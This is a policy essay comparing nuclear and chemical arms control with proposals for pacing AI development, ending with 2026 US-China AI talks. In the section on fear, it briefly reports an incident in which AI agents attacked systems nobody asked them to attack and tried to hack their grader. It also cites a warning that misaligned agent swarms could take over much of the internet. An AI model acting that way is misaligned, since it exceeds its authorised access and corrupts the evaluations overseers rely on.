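| Ghouta, Syria, 2013 (sarin) | The United States, France and others blamed the government; UN inspectors confirmed sarin but had no mandate to name a culprit | An American threat to bomb; Syria joined the CWC |
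| Khan Shaykhun, Syria, 2017 (sarin) | Joint UN and OPCW investigators blamed the government | An American missile strike on an air base |
| Ltamenah, Syria, 2017 (sarin and chlorine) | OPCW investigators blamed the air force in 2020 | Syria lost its vote in the OPCW in 2021 |
| Douma, Syria, 2018 (chlorine) | OPCW investigators blamed the air force in 2023 | American, British and French air strikes, a week after the attack |
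| Salisbury, England, 2018 (Novichok) | Britain blamed Russian military intelligence | Allies expelled about 150 Russian diplomats; sanctions |
| Alexei Navalny, Russia, 2020 (Novichok) | Germany and its allies blamed the Russian state | European, British and American sanctions |
| Ukraine, since 2022 (chloropicrin and tear gas) | The United States in 2024 and Dutch and German intelligence in 2025 blamed Russian forces | Sanctions on Russian officers and units |

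Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 under threat of military action. The United States was preparing to strike after the Ghouta chemical attack killed hundreds of people in the suburbs of Damascus. Russia then proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and the last of them left the country on foreign ships in June 2014.

The declaration was incomplete. OPCW experts spent the next decade asking about gaps in it, and most of their questions were still open when President Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024. Attacks with chlorine had resumed in spring 2014, before the last shipment left. Syria gave up most of a large stockpile under the convention, but its government kept using gas.

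Russia protected Syria from investigators in November 2017 by vetoing the renewal of the joint team that had blamed the Syrian government for the Khan Shaykhun attack. The following June, a majority of OPCW members voted to let the organisation name culprits itself. The vote is a good example of members repairing a treaty, but losing it was a light punishment for killing people with sarin. The air strikes punished Syria more severely but did not follow the convention's procedures.

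Since Assad's fall, Syria has followed the pattern of Libya, where a new government revealed what the old one had hidden. In March 2025 the new foreign minister told the OPCW that Syria would find and destroy whatever remained of Assad's chemical weapons. Inspectors had more than a hundred suspected sites to check, several times the number Assad had declared, and some of the people who knew about them had fled.

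The Russian cases test the convention more, because Russia is a founding member and can veto Security Council action. In March 2018 Sergei Skripal, a former Russian officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter were poisoned in Salisbury. They survived, but a local woman, Dawn Sturgess, died that July after spraying herself from a discarded perfume bottle that held the poison. The OPCW confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical without saying who had used it. In 2025 a British public inquiry concluded that Putin must have authorised the operation.

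Two years after the Salisbury poisoning, doctors in Berlin found that a similar nerve agent had poisoned Alexei Navalny, the leading Russian opposition politician. The expulsions and sanctions that followed Salisbury had evidently not deterred a second attack.

In Ukraine, Russian troops have dropped gas grenades from drones to drive soldiers out of trenches. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows police to use tear gas but bans it as a method of warfare. OPCW laboratories have found tear gas in samples from the front line but have not attributed its use to either side. Chloropicrin is more serious because it was used as a choking agent in the First World War. By mid-2025 Ukraine had counted more than 9,000 gas incidents and linked at least three deaths directly to the gas. Most of the soldiers killed in these attacks were hit by shells or drones after leaving cover.

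In November 2023 Russia failed for the first time to win re-election to the OPCW's council. Member states probably acted as much out of anger at the whole invasion of Ukraine as out of anger at the use of chemicals there.

These breaches are serious but smaller than Iraq's gas warfare in the 1980s, which the Security Council did not punish. Syria and Russia received at least some punishment, and no government has announced that it is rearming with chemical weapons. It is hard to tell whether penalties kept the attacks small or the attackers never wanted larger ones.

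### Decay, or bending without mass defection

Among states that have kept their promises, South Korea is the most likely to show a loss of will. In a 2025 survey by the Asan Institute, a research organisation in Seoul, 76 per cent of South Koreans supported building their own nuclear weapons, the highest figure since its surveys began in 2010. North Korea's arsenal and doubts about American protection help explain this support.

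Public support for a South Korean nuclear bomb falls when people consider consequences such as sanctions or the end of the American alliance. In 2023, the government-funded Korea Institute for National Unification found 60 per cent in favour, but fewer than 40 per cent once interviewers mentioned such consequences. Experts are also less supportive than the public. When CSIS surveyed South Korean officials, scholars and business leaders for a 2024 study, 53 per cent opposed a national bomb and 34 per cent supported one.

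Most South Koreans have supported building nuclear weapons for more than a decade, but the government has not started a weapons programme, so polls alone are a poor guide to policy. In April 2023 the government restated its commitment to the NPT in return for a larger role in American nuclear planning. But in November 2025 the United States, which had opposed even one South Korean reprocessing plant in the 1970s, agreed to support South Korean nuclear-powered submarines and a process leading to civilian enrichment and reprocessing. South Korea can now move closer to being able to build a bomb without breaking the treaty, through steps the United States has approved.

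The argument that the regime is decaying is strong on great-power limits. The caps on arsenals are gone, China and France are adding warheads, and the five nuclear-weapon states will not promise to negotiate. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) attributes the failed review conference to both the Iran war and the five states' resistance to serious talks. On this view, the nuclear-weapon states have abandoned their side of the bargain, and non-nuclear states will eventually stop keeping theirs.

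The rival reading is that the regime can withstand shocks. Ukraine, Iran and South Korea are all still in the NPT, even though Ukraine lost territory to one of its security guarantors, Iran has been through two bombing campaigns, and South Korea borders a hostile nuclear state. North Korea's exit more than twenty years ago has not set off the chain of new nuclear states that officials had feared.

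So far, the second reading fits the bar on new holders better, while the first fits the caps. The two readings lead to different predictions. One state has left the NPT in 56 years. At that rate, the chance of one exit in any five-year period is about 9 per cent, and the chance of two is less than half a per cent. An Iranian exit would therefore be only modest evidence of general decay, especially after the attacks. A second country's exit soon afterwards would be much stronger evidence. Saudi Arabia is the obvious candidate, since its crown prince said in 2018 that it would match an Iranian bomb as soon as possible. The rate is very rough because it is based on a single case, but even if it were far off, two exits would still be much less likely than one.

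Withdrawal from the treaty may also come too late to be a useful warning, because a government can build enrichment plants before it leaves. It would be more informative if several countries started enriching uranium without a civilian need, or if allies of the United States refused inspections they now accept. An American nuclear test would provide some evidence about both readings. If Russia and China then tested too while other states kept their promises, the strongest powers would again have dropped a limit on themselves without ending the limits on everyone else.

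## What comparisons with AI show

Rival governments have never agreed to slow AI, so researchers have no inspection results or compliance figures to study. Instead, they take an episode from the history of nuclear or chemical weapons, work out which features made it end as it did, and ask whether AI shares them. This can expose a bad analogy. For example, the SALT agreements held partly because satellites could count missile silos, so they are a poor model for anything a satellite cannot see. But a comparison cannot predict what Washington and Beijing will do, because each episode happened only once and another episode usually supports the opposite prediction.

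### A review of 43 studies

Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, searched academic databases, preprints and the wider web in 2025 for English-language works that use nuclear history to advise on AI, and reviewed 43 of them. The review excludes works that discuss the analogy without examining a nuclear case or theory, and works whose only proposal is that existing law should cover AI weapons.

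Some of the 43 works cover how societies cope with a transformative technology in its first years. Katja Grace studied the physicist Leó Szilárd's attempts to keep fission research secret before the war, which had limited success at best. Others deal with strategy between rival powers. In a model by Stafford and colleagues, spending on safety can raise the total risk, because it encourages developers to deploy immature systems sooner. A larger group discusses international institutions as models, most often the IAEA, though most of these works also stress that the agency's methods would fit software badly. The rest use the regulation of nuclear power stations as a model for domestic safety rules, such as requiring developers to show in advance that their risks stay below a set threshold.

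Hatz argues that many uses of the nuclear comparison do not require AI to resemble nuclear technology, in reply to critics who often say the two differ too much for the comparison to help. Nuclear strategy provides terms for discussing deterrence and stability. Failures such as the Baruch Plan show what to avoid. Radical ideas for AI are also easier to discuss because officials once seriously considered an equally radical one, putting all dangerous atomic work under an international body.

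That is a good defence of studying nuclear history, but it gives less support to people who cite the treaties as grounds for optimism. A warning can be useful even if the cases differ, but the claim that rivals could reach such agreements again requires the cases to be similar in the ways that mattered. The selection of works also favours the analogy, since a scholar who found no nuclear lessons for AI would have had little reason to write one that qualified for inclusion.

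### The argument in steps

The optimistic argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Governments that distrusted each other agreed to limit nuclear and chemical weapons.
2. The agreements caused some of the restraint that followed.
3. Certain features of the weapons, and of the politics around them, made this possible.
4. AI shares enough of those features.
5. Therefore rival governments could agree to slow AI, and the agreement would work.

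The treaties themselves establish the first claim, which shows that even governments this hostile can agree on something important. The evidence that agreements caused restraint is good in some cases, such as Iran's enrichment under the 2015 deal, and weak in others. Whether any of this applies to AI depends on the fourth claim, which some features in the table support and others count against.

| Feature | Nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons | Advanced AI |
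|---|---|---|---|
| Main physical input | Fissile material from large plants | Ordinary industrial chemicals | Advanced chips from a few companies |
| Military value | Very high from the first bomb | Low against troops with masks and suits | Rises with performance |
| Profit from the thing to be limited | None from warheads | Negligible by the 1980s | Very large |
| Main developers | Governments | Governments, with company supplies | Companies |
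| Making another | Needs more fissile material | Needs more agent | Copying a file |
| Time between generations | Years | Years or decades | Months |
| Agreement about the danger | Wide after Hiroshima | Wide after the First World War | Disputed |

### Chips and fissile material

Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, describe the nuclear regime as essentially an export cartel. A cartel works only if its members control something outsiders cannot get elsewhere. For nuclear weapons, that is plutonium or enriched uranium, and they think AI has no equivalent.

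Computing power comes closest. Nvidia dominates the design of the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan dominates their production, using machines from one Dutch company, ASML. Horowitz and Kahn accept that this gives governments some control but expect that control to fade. Smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of Nvidia chips into China, Chinese companies have a strong incentive to learn to make their own, and better algorithms get more out of the same hardware.

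Girish Sastry and colleagues, whose 2024 work Hatz reviews, argue for controlling chips anyway. Hardware is tangible and comes from a concentrated supply chain, so governments can control it in ways they can't control data or algorithms. Sastry and colleagues concede that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive. They add that controlling hardware may no longer achieve much if someone releases a trained model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned.

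Fissile material is less exclusive than this contrast suggests, because about two dozen countries can already make it or could fairly soon. The bigger difference is that a bomb takes kilograms of plutonium however good its designers are, while the number of chips needed to train a model with a given ability can fall as methods improve. Suppose that training a model with some dangerous ability takes 100,000 chips today and that better methods cut the number by two-thirds each year. Four years later it would take about 1,200. A limit on chips would have to tighten every year just to keep the same ability out of reach. It might still provide the year or two of delay that advocates of pacing want, but it would be a poor basis for a permanent bar on new holders, like the one in the NPT.

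People can also use chips without possessing them, by renting computing power from data centres. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department moved to restrict Chinese access to advanced chips in overseas data centres, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Nuclear exporters never faced this problem with plutonium, which cannot be rented for remote use.

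### Checking a limit

Mauricio Baker, another writer Hatz covers, studied nuclear verification and is more hopeful than most. He thinks the difficulties with AI could be reduced to a level that nuclear inspectors have handled before if governments focus on chips and develop verification methods early.

Chips are separate items, so inspectors could count them exactly, as they count fuel assemblies at a reactor. The problem is undeclared chips, since a register that covered 99 per cent of five million chips would still miss 50,000. But a big secret data centre would be hard to hide, because it would need the kind of electricity supply that made inspectors suspicious at Tarmiya in Iraq.

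It is harder to tell what the chips are used for, because the same chips can answer customers' questions or train a new model. Amodei proposes that every leading AI company give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check how it trains its models as well as the finished product. Anthropic has committed to this on its own. Within one country, this resembles bank supervision, which Amodei cites as a precedent. Between rival countries, it would run into the problem that Coe and Vaynman found in arms control, since a foreign evaluator who learned enough to confirm compliance would also learn how the company builds its models. Engineers got around a similar problem by devising a missile sensor for the INF Treaty, but nobody can improvise a device like that during a crisis.

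IFP, a Washington research organisation, therefore wants the US government to use its talks with China to start preparing verification measures and joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities, in order to keep the option of a deal open. Arms control offers some support for this, since the satellites used to verify limits on missiles were in place before the limits were agreed.

### What more capable AI is worth

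Horowitz and Kahn also argue that even the oldest and crudest nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, while AI becomes useful gradually. They see this as a reason to reject the nonproliferation model for AI, because there is no single threshold to stop countries from crossing.

For a cap between two leading powers, though, it might help that AI's value increases gradually. A government that cheats a little gains only a little, so its rival can tolerate imperfect monitoring. For the same reason, a limit of a hundred warheads is easier to police than a limit of zero in the formal models.

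This holds only while AI's value grows gradually. Horowitz and Kahn allow that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, could give its creator a lasting advantage, though they call the concept unproven. Amodei thinks AI is already speeding up the development of its successors, in which case a small lead could grow quickly. The people most worried about AI therefore tend to describe a technology for which cheating in secret would bring large gains.

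Comparisons with AI also describe a technology that might harm whoever builds it. Suppose that a decisive lead is worth 20 points to a government that keeps control of its AI, and that losing control is worth minus 100. If the government puts the chance of losing control at 2 per cent, racing is worth 17.6 points on average. At 10 per cent it is worth 8, and above about 17 per cent its value is negative. So two governments with the same interests could take opposite views of a treaty because they judge the risk differently. This problem was much smaller with nuclear weapons, since a government could expect to build one safely and store it.

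### Companies and profits

Horowitz and Kahn point out that nuclear power supplies less than 10 per cent of the world's energy, while AI has uses throughout the economy. Nuclear negotiators could also separate reactors, the profitable product, from weapons fairly well, whereas the AI model that a company sells is often the same one that worries people.

Chemical weapons are the closer precedent here because the Chemical Weapons Convention also had to deal with private companies and dual-use goods. But chemical companies had almost nothing to lose from a ban on war gases, whereas AI companies would be limiting their main product. The heads of several AI companies have nonetheless called for slower progress, going further than chemical executives did in the 1920s. Amodei notes that some useful forms of coordination among companies would be legally difficult without government support.

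A government could also order its own weapons laboratories to stop testing, as President Clinton effectively did. In AI, company heads give the orders. Gibbons compares these executives to an American president, who alone can decide to launch nuclear weapons, because they too individually make decisions that could eventually harm millions. The comparison is imperfect, as Gibbons says, because the harm from an AI model comes later, when other people misuse it.

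### Copying, speed and fear

Governments can count and dismantle warheads, but they cannot track down every copy of an AI model that thousands of people have downloaded. Abolition on the lines of the CWC therefore looks close to impossible for AI that is already public. This objection applies less to pacing, which concerns models that have not been trained yet and so cannot have been copied.

Speed is a harder problem. In September 2026 Amodei wrote that within 6 to 12 months a misaligned swarm of AI agents might be able to take over much of the internet. Negotiators took about three years to turn the first draft of the NPT into a treaty open for signature, and the Geneva conference had chemical weapons on its agenda for 24 years before it finished the CWC. At that pace, several generations of AI would arrive before a treaty was ready to sign.

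Governments have sometimes moved faster without a treaty. The 1958 halt to nuclear testing was arranged within months and lasted almost three years, longer than the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for. It is probably the most encouraging precedent for pacing, though the record burst of tests that followed is a warning. If AI companies stopped training large models but continued their research, they might end the pause with a backlog of ideas to try, as the weapons designers did.

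Several works in Hatz's review point out that AI has had no event like Hiroshima to persuade governments of the danger. Amodei treats an incident at OpenAI in 2026 as a warning of that kind. A swarm of the company's AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading them. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal. A worse accident might change more minds, but Hiroshima did not produce an agreement in 1946, and the test ban came only after years of fallout and the Cuban missile crisis.

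### Two kinds of criticism

Horowitz and Kahn criticize nonproliferation, but pacing is closer to arms control. Much of what they say about smuggling and open models matters less if the only aim is to slow the two leading countries, though it would matter again once a third country was close to catching up. The superpowers faced the same problem in the 1960s and dealt with it through the NPT, so a pacing deal that lasted more than a few years would probably need some nonproliferation as well.

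Their preferred models include the US Food and Drug Administration, the International Civil Aviation Organization and the Law of the Sea. These bodies and agreements help people use widely available things safely. They would suit many present uses of AI, but none exists to slow a technology down. Civil aviation rules, for example, make aircraft safer without trying to stop one country from building better ones first. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether anyone should slow AI at all, which a comparison with uranium cannot settle.

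Gibbons objects instead that the nuclear analogy often encourages a race, so the two critiques have less in common than their titles suggest. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire advanced AI, and in February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons wants the US government to have more time to deal with the threats from advanced AI, which is close to what advocates of pacing want.

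### Threats, limits and exits

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues draw on nuclear deterrence, while others draw on treaties. As Hatz explains, they adapt mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". Each power could attack the others' AI infrastructure, which might deter any of them from trying to dominate the rest with superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues would combine this threat with efforts to keep dangerous AI from rogue actors and to make the United States more competitive.

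The analogy with mutual assured destruction is looser than the name implies. That doctrine deterred governments from using weapons they already had, but this threat has to deter them from building something. The nearest nuclear parallels are preventive attacks, such as the 2025 bombing of Iran's nuclear sites, after which inspectors lost track of the country's enriched uranium. A threat to data centres might work better, since they are large and easy to find, but the nuclear record gives little reason to expect such deterrence to be stable.

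Proposals for agreed limits borrow more directly from treaties. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest an "NPT+", in which a limited group would hold advanced AI, accept rules on its use and share the benefits. Hatz notes that arrangements run by a club of advanced states risk creating a hierarchy like the one critics see in the NPT. The Toda Peace Institute, which would avoid such a club, wants a United Nations process on verifying advanced AI before the next major leap in capability, and a body with authority to certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary. This body would resemble the international authority in the 1946 plans but have narrower powers.

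Any agreement to limit the pace of AI development would need terms for leaving it, like the NPT's three months' notice. A right to leave makes a limit easier to accept, particularly when nobody knows what the technology will be able to do in two years. Three months might be enough if every member had complied, because they could all restart from roughly where they stopped. But a member that had secretly gathered chips and tested new methods would have a head start, much like a state that stockpiled nuclear material before leaving the NPT. The notice period would have to be long enough for the others to discover this and catch up, so its length should depend on how good the inspections are.

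### Slowing down from in front

Amodei proposes a sequence of steps for slowing AI development, though he says they need not follow a strict order. The first is to place evaluators inside companies. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Coordination with authoritarian governments would come last, to the extent that it is possible. He argues that coordinated pacing could buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". In effect, democracies would slow down only as far as their lead over China allows.

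According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Dario Amodei's second essay keeps to this position. Amodei argues that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways of restraining China, and he supports three bills, Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. Anthropic, the company he runs, has separately argued that democracies must lead in AI and that their main task is to avoid squandering their advantage in computing power.

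This closely fits the definition of consolidation, because the leader would restrict its rival's access to the technology before accepting limits itself. However, the motive may still be caution.

Slowing down within a lead gains no more time than the lead itself, unless the leader also slows the follower. If the United States is eight months ahead and halves its speed while China keeps its pace, China catches up after 16 months. The United States will have made eight months' worth of progress by then, which leaves eight extra months for safety work. If it slowed less, the lead would last longer, but the total delay by the time China caught up would still be eight months. Export controls might slow China, and so might the American slowdown itself, if Chinese developers learn from American models. To get a year or two, Amodei needs a lead that long, effective controls or an agreement with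 China.

Spying could shorten the lead as well. Toby Ord, in another of the works Hatz reviews, studied how Soviet agents got through the security of the wartime bomb project. He concluded that key ideas about AI would leak even under security that strict, so rivals would be close behind and the leader would have very little time for safety research.

The end of American nuclear testing in 1992 is the best support in the record for a leader slowing down while it is ahead, since the United States kept its advantage and the other recognised nuclear powers had all stopped testing by 1996. But a warhead design that worked in 1992 still works now, while an AI model from two years ago is well behind the best. A leader in AI that stops advancing will therefore keep its lead only if it can keep its rival from catching up.

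### Why the follower might refuse

Goldstein and Salib want the United States to be ready to threaten throttling to push China towards a mutual deal. They expect China to refuse permanent second place, which fits France and China's refusal to sign the 1963 test ban.

The record of threats is less encouraging. American pressure worked on South Korea and Taiwan, but both relied on the United States for protection, and China does not. A closer parallel is the American plan to build new chemical weapons while negotiating a ban on them, which gave the Soviet Union a reason to bargain. But the superpowers agreed on terms even though Congress would not pay for the main weapon, so it is hard to say how much the threat contributed.

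If the threat depends on chips, it will weaken as China's own chips improve, so Goldstein and Salib's strategy favours bargaining soon. AsiaOne reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Chinese companies were ordering few of the Nvidia chips they could legally buy, because China was trying to develop its own. He thought China was probably many years behind.

Chinese strategists may also draw lessons from the Cold War. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, Mark Beall recalls telling a counterpart in Beijing how long the superpowers had taken to build nuclear coordination after the Cuban missile crisis. The counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." A government that identifies with the losing side would find the precedent less attractive, though one remark is not evidence of government policy and arms control did not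 bring down the Soviet Union.

### Waiting for parity

According to Hatz's summary, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the NPT became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both stood to gain from stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. They doubt that AI will have a similar basis for agreement until the major powers share an idea of what stability would look like and see some benefit in mutual restraint.

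The dates fit, although several other things changed in the same years. The NPT is also an awkward example for pacing, because it mainly limited countries other than the superpowers. SALT I is a better example, because it was the first time the superpowers capped their own missiles. They signed it in 1972, when the Soviet Union had roughly caught up. The United States was still ahead when they signed the earlier test ban, which let both keep developing warheads. This suggests that rivals can agree on modest limits before they are equal, but tend not to limit their main competition until they are closer to equal.

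Waiting for parity could be dangerous if the worst risks arrive first. It might also take the race through its most dangerous stage, since competition in Stafford and colleagues' model is particularly dangerous when the competitors are closely matched. But two governments can share a vulnerability without being able to destroy each other. If both feared losing control of their own AI, they would have a common interest in slowing down, whoever was ahead. The Center for American Progress, a research organisation, similarly says that pacing requires mutual self-interest but not mutual trust. It adds that key groups may not take up the idea until Washington or Beijing signals that pacing is at least possible.

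### Where the talks stand

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva channel did not continue under the next American administration, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Trump and Xi agreed to start a new dialogue in May 2026. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) found the lack of official talks over the preceding two years remarkable.

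On 20 September Bessent proposed a system for the US and China to alert each other to AI incidents, but he left chip export controls out of the discussion (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). The first round of the two countries' new dialogue took place that month, while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails on AI (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements from the two governments, which set up a regular dialogue and a channel for incidents.

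Bessent said in November that he also expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that a week later the governments had still not said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert.

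Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump opposed global rules that might stifle AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety. China's account of the meeting did not describe any specific safety mechanism (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The next day Bessent announced that the leaders had agreed AI should not launch major military operations without human involvement. Neither government has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

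As of early December 2026, the United States and China have agreed to talk, to warn each other of accidents and to keep people involved in major military decisions. They have not agreed to slow or cap AI development. The incident channel resembles the hotline that Washington and Moscow agreed to set up in June 1963. The hotline limited no weapons, but Washington and Moscow signed the test ban less than two months later. By then they had been negotiating about tests for five years, whereas the United States and China have not begun to negotiate a limit on AI. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.
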